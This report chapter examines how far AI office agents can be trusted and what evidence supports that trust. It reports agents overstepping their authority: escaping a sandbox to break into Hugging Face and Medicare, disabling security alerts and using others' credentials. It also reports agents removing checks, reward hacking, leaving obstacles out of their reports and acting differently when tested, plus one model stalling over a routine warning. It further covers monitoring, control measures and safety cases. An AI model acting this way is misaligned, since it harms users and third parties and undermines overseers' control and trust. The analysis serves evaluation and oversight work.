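*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe et al., 2026) measured harmful actions as well as success in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. Agents did 20 ordinary tasks and 24 safety tasks. In the safety tasks, they had to respect a constraint, such as keeping salary data confidential. A harmful action in these tasks, such as deleting protected emails, received a negative score, while doing nothing scored 0.

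With full instructions, agents succeeded in 39–64% of runs at the ordinary tasks and acted unsafely in 7–33% of runs at the safety tasks. The two rates come from different tasks, so they don't show how often a successful run also did harm. These are the results for six models in the OpenClaw harness:

| Model | Ordinary tasks: success | Safety tasks: harmful action | Safety tasks: completed safely |
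|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate and tied for the highest rate of harm, while GPT-5.4 did the least harm and came fifth on success. However, the differences among the top five models were not statistically significant, and Opus 4.6's true rate of harm could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 40%. The study is therefore poor evidence that better agents are more dangerous, though it does show that a buyer cannot infer how safe an agent is from its success rate.

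A low rate of harm can also mean that an agent did very little. GPT-5.4 refused to proceed in 39 runs because of a routine warning. Among runs that ended in either harm or safe completion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, had the highest share of harmful runs at 47%, compared with 32% for Opus 4.6 and about 15% for GPT-5.4.

Some of the harm came from agents doing more than the user wanted. When a user wanted a one-time mailbox cleanup, Opus 4.6 created at least 23 permanent filters. Sonnet 4.6, asked to lock down sensitive files, also withdrew a blog draft that the user had made public on purpose.

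A rule about whom to obey helps only if the agent can tell who has the authority to give orders. In one failure, a legal document barred staff from amending contracts until the company had notified its clients. Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, noticed the restriction. But its instructions also told it to reject commands embedded in documents, as a defence against prompt injection. It classified the legal restriction as such a command and changed all five contracts.

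Li, Choe and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke violations, so violations may be less common in ordinary office work. They also didn't test people on the same tasks for comparison. On ShellBench's everyday tasks, about a tenth of otherwise correct runs failed a safety criterion.

### Agents outside their limits

Some agents went beyond their authority on real systems in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents left their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Anadolu, OpenAI said the agents gained access to secret information that they could use to cheat on the test. The incident combined reward hacking with a breach of authority, because OpenAI could not have given the agents permission to attack another company.

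Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into the system of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Whatever the task, neither OpenAI nor a user could have authorized this, because the system belonged to neither of them. OpenAI found more than 50 further cases in which agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to photo-sharing websites. Permission to use an image does not include permission to publish it, just as Mac's agent was allowed to read his balances but not to share them.

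An agent that misreads an instruction can also exceed its authority. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. The user had the authority to ask for fewer messages, but that request gave the agent no reason to think it could switch off a safeguard that protected other people.

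### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and did not always accurately report what it had done. Engadget adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission.

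Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that the model had largely overcome the "laziness" of earlier models. It seems plausible that this change is connected to the safety failures, since an agent that gives up less easily has more occasions to try something it shouldn't, but OpenAI still had to investigate the cause. It planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with rewards for the right behaviour, which will work only as well as the scores measure that behaviour.

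GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as the previous Astra model, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, particularly those with agents. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. An expenses agent with this fault might fail to open an airline's invoice link and hand in the spreadsheet without mentioning it, leaving the employee unaware of a gap she could have fixed in a few minutes.

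GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its results harder to interpret. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect models to behave better when they know they are being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models even if the measured rates are inaccurate.

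OpenAI also has other agents change a model's tasks and surroundings until it misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. Because the agents look for the worst cases, their findings show what can happen but not how often.

### Are newer models better behaved?

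There is good evidence that agents now follow rules better in ordinary work. Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones on τ-bench's airline tasks.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports progress on less structured work. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of browsing and office work, it was much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions, such as making a transaction without permission.

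The same overview reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so the halving may overstate the improvement. In a hypothetical example, if monitors caught 90 of 100 cases with Sol but only 60% of cases with Astra, half as many flags (45) would mean 75 actual cases, a fall of a quarter instead of a half. Much of the improvement is probably real, though, because the monitors check an agent's actions as well as its reasoning.

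Experts disagree about how much the incidents prove. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that AI companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do, and he cautioned against treating every such case as "rogue AI". Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, finds it harder to explain the incidents as publicity now that similar behaviour has appeared in other organisations' tests.

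Some of those tests were also flawed. Claude models escaped their test environments on three occasions, and Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations. Such cases are weaker evidence of what an agent would do behind properly set limits. But office systems are often misconfigured too, with passwords in shared folders and former employees' accounts still open. An agent that treats whatever it can reach as permitted will eventually find something it has no authority to use.

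## What evidence would justify trusting an agent with consequential tasks?

How much evidence an agent needs depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a supplier's invoice takes €10 of an employee's time, and a wrong payment costs €1,000 on average to put right. An agent that pays correctly saves the firm €10, and one that pays wrongly costs it €990, because the firm still saves the employee's time. If a success is worth B, a failure costs L and the agent succeeds with probability p, delegation gains p × B − (1 − p) × L on average. This is positive only when

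p > L / (B + L)

In the example, the threshold is 990/1,000, or 99%, because a failure costs 99 times as much as a success is worth. An agent that gets 98% of invoices right would lose the firm an average of €10 per invoice.

This calculation assumes that the employee never makes mistakes. If she gets one invoice in 200 wrong, her errors cost an average of €5 per invoice, and the agent needs only 98.5% accuracy to do better. A firm should therefore measure its staff's error rate before it sets a target for the agent.

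### Checking costs and ruinous losses

Checking lowers the success rate that the agent needs. Suppose a check costs €4 and catches 90% of wrong payments, which the employee then handles herself:

| Invoices the agent gets right | Average gain without checks | Average gain with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | −€50.00 | −€0.54 |
| 98% | −€10.00 | €3.82 |
| 99% | €0.00 | €4.91 |
| 99.9% | €9.00 | €5.89 |

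With checks, delegation is worthwhile once the agent is about 94.5% reliable. Above about 99.55%, the checks cost more than they save, but the firm needs good evidence that the agent is that reliable before it drops them. Automatic checks also add computing costs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models' tool use adds 20% to the computing being monitored, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

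Averages are a poor guide to losses that a firm could not survive. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 invoices a year, saves €10 on each, and has a one-in-a-million chance per invoice of emptying a €5 million account. The expected loss is €5 per invoice, so delegation appears to gain €5 per invoice. But the firm has a 9.5% chance of losing the account in any one year, and a 63% chance over ten years. If that loss would bankrupt the firm, it could not recover the money through savings on later invoices.

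Such losses need a separate limit that applies however well the agent performs on average. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues treat any decline in their safety measures as a breach of a hard constraint. For the invoice agent, the simplest limit is to never keep more in the account than the firm can afford to lose.

### What a clean record proves

An agent with failure rate f completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

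95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A firm that receives 1,000 invoices a month would need two and a half years to collect 30,000. A single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs. The agent's true failure rate must also be far below the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure, compared with 74% at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

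Testing is an impractical way to demonstrate the reliability that some industries require. Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years with 1,000 systems running continuously.

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached this conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered building a dependable system from several less dependable programs. The reliability calculation for such a system assumes that the programs fail independently, and establishing this independence at the required level would take just as much testing. Knight and Leveson's students had already shown that separately written programs can share mistakes.

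Littlewood and Strigini (1993) approached the problem from the other direction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asking what a clean record implies about the future. If someone starts with no strong opinion about a system and then sees it run for time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is about

t / (t + s)

A year without a failure gives only a 50% chance of another such year, and a 9% chance of ten more. After an agent processes 30,000 invoices without an error, the chance that it also gets the next 1,000 right is about 97%. Other evidence, such as a mathematical proof or long experience with similar systems, can justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such sources and concluded that they could not justify enough confidence for the most demanding systems.

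An invoice agent does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. But these calculations rely on four assumptions that are all questionable for agents: the runs are independent, they resemble future work, the agent stays the same, and someone notices every failure.

### Why agent tests prove less than they seem to

Real work contains cases that the tests left out. If 1% of a firm's invoices are credit notes, the tests contain none and the agent gets half of them wrong, it will fail on 0.5% of real invoices. That is 50 times the 0.01% failure rate that 30,000 tests without a failure appeared to rule out. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) cites a gap of this sort in programming. Leading models solved about 77% of SWE-bench in February 2026 but only 36% of a version that is continuously updated with new problems. The new problems may also be harder,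 so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap.

Fraudsters look for the cases an agent gets wrong and then repeat them, so a failure rate measured on honest invoices gives no upper bound on the harm a determined forger could do.

Evidence of an agent's reliability may no longer apply after an update. If the vendor replaces the model every three months, a firm that processes 1,000 invoices a month gets at most 3,000 live runs of each version, which is too few to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Replaying stored invoices through each new version is much quicker, but it tests only situations the firm has already met.

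A grader can miss real failures or report false ones, and both errors matter. If it misses 40% of wrong payments at random, the upper bound on the failure rate after n runs with no reported failures rises from 3/n to 5/n. If it always misses one kind of wrong payment, such as a payment to a supplier with nearly the right name, more runs will not reveal the problem. A grader that wrongly reports one failure in every 1,000 good runs would produce about 30 false alarms in 30,000 good runs, so a person has to examine each reported failure before judging the agent's record.

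Tests provide less evidence when their failures are linked. Suppose the 30,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers, and the agent either always reads a supplier's layout correctly or always misreads it. The firm has in effect run only 300 tests, and can conclude only that the agent probably misreads fewer than 1% of suppliers. Copies of an agent also fail together. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that on a platform where staff build their own agents, one faulty set of access rights would appear in every agent at once. A firm that assessed each agent separately could easily miss it.

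Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of the runs it takes for real work and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in real work. The measured rate can also be too high, as it was in OpenAI's study of warnings.

A partial remedy is to count only the runs in which the model's written reasoning shows no sign that it recognised a test. If it mentions a test in 900 of 3,000 clean runs, the other 2,100 support a bound of about 0.14% instead of 0.1%. However, a model might recognise a test without writing so. A firm can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent real invoices as they arrive and holding back its payments until someone has compared them with the employee's. The agent then has few clues that it is being tested, because the invoices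 are the ones it would handle in normal use.

### What driverless cars can teach

Driverless cars, the best-known case of people trusting a learning-based system with their lives, raise the same statistical problem. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) started from the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. They concluded that test driving alone could not show whether the cars met that standard before they went into use.

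Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, began with small areas and gathered evidence as it expanded. In a peer-reviewed study from 2025, Waymo's researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated crash rates for human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo had an interest in the result, but outsiders could examine the method and the crash reports.

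The study could show little about deaths. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, ordinary drivers would cause 0.6 deaths on average over that distance, so a fleet no safer than people would have a better than even chance of causing none. The serious injuries were informative because they are more common. A firm can likewise learn from an invoice agent's small errors, such as a wrong cost centre, long before it sees a large misdirected payment. Using small errors to predict large ones is risky, though, because the large ones may have different causes.

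Evidence about a software agent can also be limited to a bounded domain, as Waymo's evidence is limited to particular cities. A firm's evidence might cover invoices in euros from existing suppliers. Comparing the agent with people under the same conditions is also more useful than demanding perfection.

Other advantages of the car companies are harder to reproduce:

- A mile is a fairly standard unit of exposure, but two invoices can differ enormously in difficulty.
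- A serious crash rarely goes unnoticed, while a duplicate payment may do so for months.
- Police and insurers keep records of human crashes, whereas many firms have no reliable count of their own payment errors.
- A car can usually pull over. An agent that stops halfway through a batch of payments may leave some paid twice when another run starts.

Hsu and colleagues add that agents can take a far wider range of actions than a vehicle that carries passengers between two points. An agent's operating area must therefore list the actions it may take as well as the kind of work it may do.

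### Safety cases

Tests alone prove too little, so engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power combine them with other evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases for the most advanced AI models, so that developers would have to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

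For the invoice agent, the top claim might be that wrong payments will cost less than €1,000 in an average month. The firm could support it as follows:

1. Tests on 3,000 representative invoices, all clean, show that the agent probably gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 wrong. At 1,000 invoices a month, that is at most one wrong payment a month on average.
2. The bank refuses any payment from the agent above €500, so one wrong payment a month costs at most €500 plus the work of correcting it.
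3. Someone compares all payments with suppliers' statements every week, so an error cannot repeat itself for long.
4. Records of past mistakes show whether the first three points have held in practice.

Without the limit, the same assurance would require tens of thousands more tests. Readers can also see from the argument what would undermine it, such as the agent being able to split a €5,000 payment into ten smaller ones.

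The chance of catching an agent's errors depends on how it is monitored. If the agent makes one wrong payment a month and an employee checks a random 5% of payments, she will find an error about once every 20 months. Comparing every payment with the suppliers' statements is far more likely to catch each error.

### OpenAI's proposal of September 2026

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers be required to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a leading model. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

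The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes a proposal under which developers would clean their training tasks so that reward hacking is not rewarded, attack their own test environments to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. They would also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. Automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, to avoid teaching the model to hide its intentions.

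According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

These guidelines cover training, not the use of finished agents, so an employer could not use them to decide whether to let an agent pay invoices. OpenAI has since applied similar ideas more widely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages, from sealed research environments to use by OpenAI employees and then by the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. For Astra, OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

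*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. Each time a job requests output from a model, a central service called Control Room checks whether the job may continue. Output ends within 35 seconds of a stop order, and all requests are refused if Control Room fails. An agent with access to payments could still send a large batch of them in 35 seconds, and stopping the model would not recall those already sent, so payment limits would remain necessary.

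OpenAI also uses its incident records as tests. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its new monitoring in place, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sealed environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also replayed cases where a model had misbehaved inside the company. It found that its safeguards caught considerably more than before, and it judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

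Replaying a past incident can show that a safeguard would have worked then, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguard will work next time, because its designers already knew about the incident. OpenAI's experience in September is more convincing. When a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured service, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

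### A reliability profile for financial agents

Hsu and colleagues designed their Agent Reliability Profile for banks and similar firms that use agents. The firm makes a limited claim that others can test, which is that the agent works reliably at a specified level of autonomy, on a specified kind of work, with specified controls and lists of permitted and prohibited actions. The claim applies to one installation, including its model, harness, tools and access rights. A vendor's test results can support the claim but cannot replace it.

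The scale of autonomy has five tiers, from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts without approval inside limits that software enforces. At T2, a person approves every important action, and at T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure. Hsu and colleagues assign the tier by what people do in practice. If the records show that staff approve everything by reflex, an agent officially at T2 counts as T3. Firms can test for this by inserting harmless but wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. A well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent that depends on an inattentive person.

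One scheme sorts actions into twelve classes, mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading a file and drafting an email rank near the bottom. Moving money is irreversible, and changing access rights or creating further agents can expand the agent's abilities. Based on actions alone, the scheme rates an agent that reads files without supervision as less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

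The evidence has three levels of strength. At Level 1, the firm compiles its own documents and settings and runs no tests. At Level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does so. The overall level is the lowest among the four parts of the claim, so an agent with independently tested actions but untested controls stays at Level 1. Some conditions are pass or fail. An agent that invents facts in a report on suspected financial crime cannot get a Profile, however good its other reports are.

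In the worked examples, the claim lapses after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. Hsu and colleagues also describe an agent that investigates problem payments at a bank. It may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but the software blocks any attempt to move money. When the vendor ships a new model, the bank suspends the Profile until it has repeated the tests.

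The design addresses the weaknesses of agent testing well, especially in how it handles updates. But it is a working draft, and Hsu and colleagues have not yet shown that firms can produce Profiles at a reasonable cost or that the measures predict real incidents. They also don't settle how many times to repeat a test or how to keep tests trustworthy when agents can recognise them. A Level 2 Profile could therefore be based on 30 runs or 30,000, so readers would need to check the number.

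### Giving an invoice agent authority in stages

A firm with 1,000 invoices a month could combine these ideas in a schedule like the following. The figures are illustrative and use the costs from the start of the section:

| What the agent may do | Entry condition | Withdrawal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Draft payments while the employee works independently | Replays 500 old invoices, some with planted instructions, without attempting a prohibited action | Any attempt at a prohibited action |
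| Propose payments for the employee to approve | At most 40 wrong drafts in 1,000 | More than 40 wrong proposals in the latest 1,000, or reviewers miss too many planted errors |
| Pay existing suppliers up to €200 each and €2,000 a day | 3,000 proposals in a row with no error, and reviewers catch at least 96 of 100 planted errors | Any wrong payment, or any week without a comparison with suppliers' statements |
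| Pay existing suppliers up to €1,000 each and €10,000 a day | 3,000 unsupervised payments with no error, to at least 300 suppliers | The same conditions, or any week in which the bank's limits fail a test |

The entry conditions follow from the calculations above. An agent that makes 40 errors in 1,000 drafts probably gets more than 94.5% right, which is enough when someone checks its work. Reviewers who catch 96 of 100 planted errors probably catch at least 90% of real ones. To work without checks, the agent needs to be right about 99.55% of the time. If proposals were independent, about 670 without an error would establish that, but the schedule requires 3,000 because invoices from the same supplier resemble one another. Proposals that the employee corrects count as errors, since she won't be there to correct them once the checks are dropped.

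With a weekly comparison, the agent can lose at most €14,000 between checks under the smaller limits and €70,000 under the larger ones. A firm that could not survive a €70,000 loss should not grant the larger limits, however good the agent's record is.

Throughout, only people may add a supplier, change a supplier's bank details or raise the agent's limits. Fraudsters often ask for a change of bank details, and a single success would send all later payments for that supplier to the wrong account.

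The whole schedule takes at least seven months, so the vendor will probably change the model partway through. If the vendor still offers the old version, the firm can keep using it while the new one drafts payments for the same invoices. Otherwise the agent should go back to proposing payments, because its record comes from a different model. The firm can repeat the schedule faster by testing the new version on stored invoices, but it should still require some live proposals because the new version may have new weaknesses.

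### What law and insurers require

No general rule yet specifies how many successful runs an employer should require of an agent. According to Hsu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires formal assessment, logging, human oversight and robustness for systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not measure how reliably a particular agent works. The high-risk duties will apply only from December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An ordinary invoice agent is unlikely to be classed as high-risk, but an agent that decides who gets a loan probably would be.

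In April 2026, US federal banking agencies issued guidance on model risk that excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks must rely on their broader risk management for these systems. Singapore's financial regulator went further in July by publishing a reference design for checking an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. Other new rules apply to developers of the most advanced models. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice.

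Insurers have no common standard of evidence either. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, links its cover for agents to an audit against its own standard. A firm should therefore ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers a payment an agent made without human approval, and what records the insurer would need for a claim.
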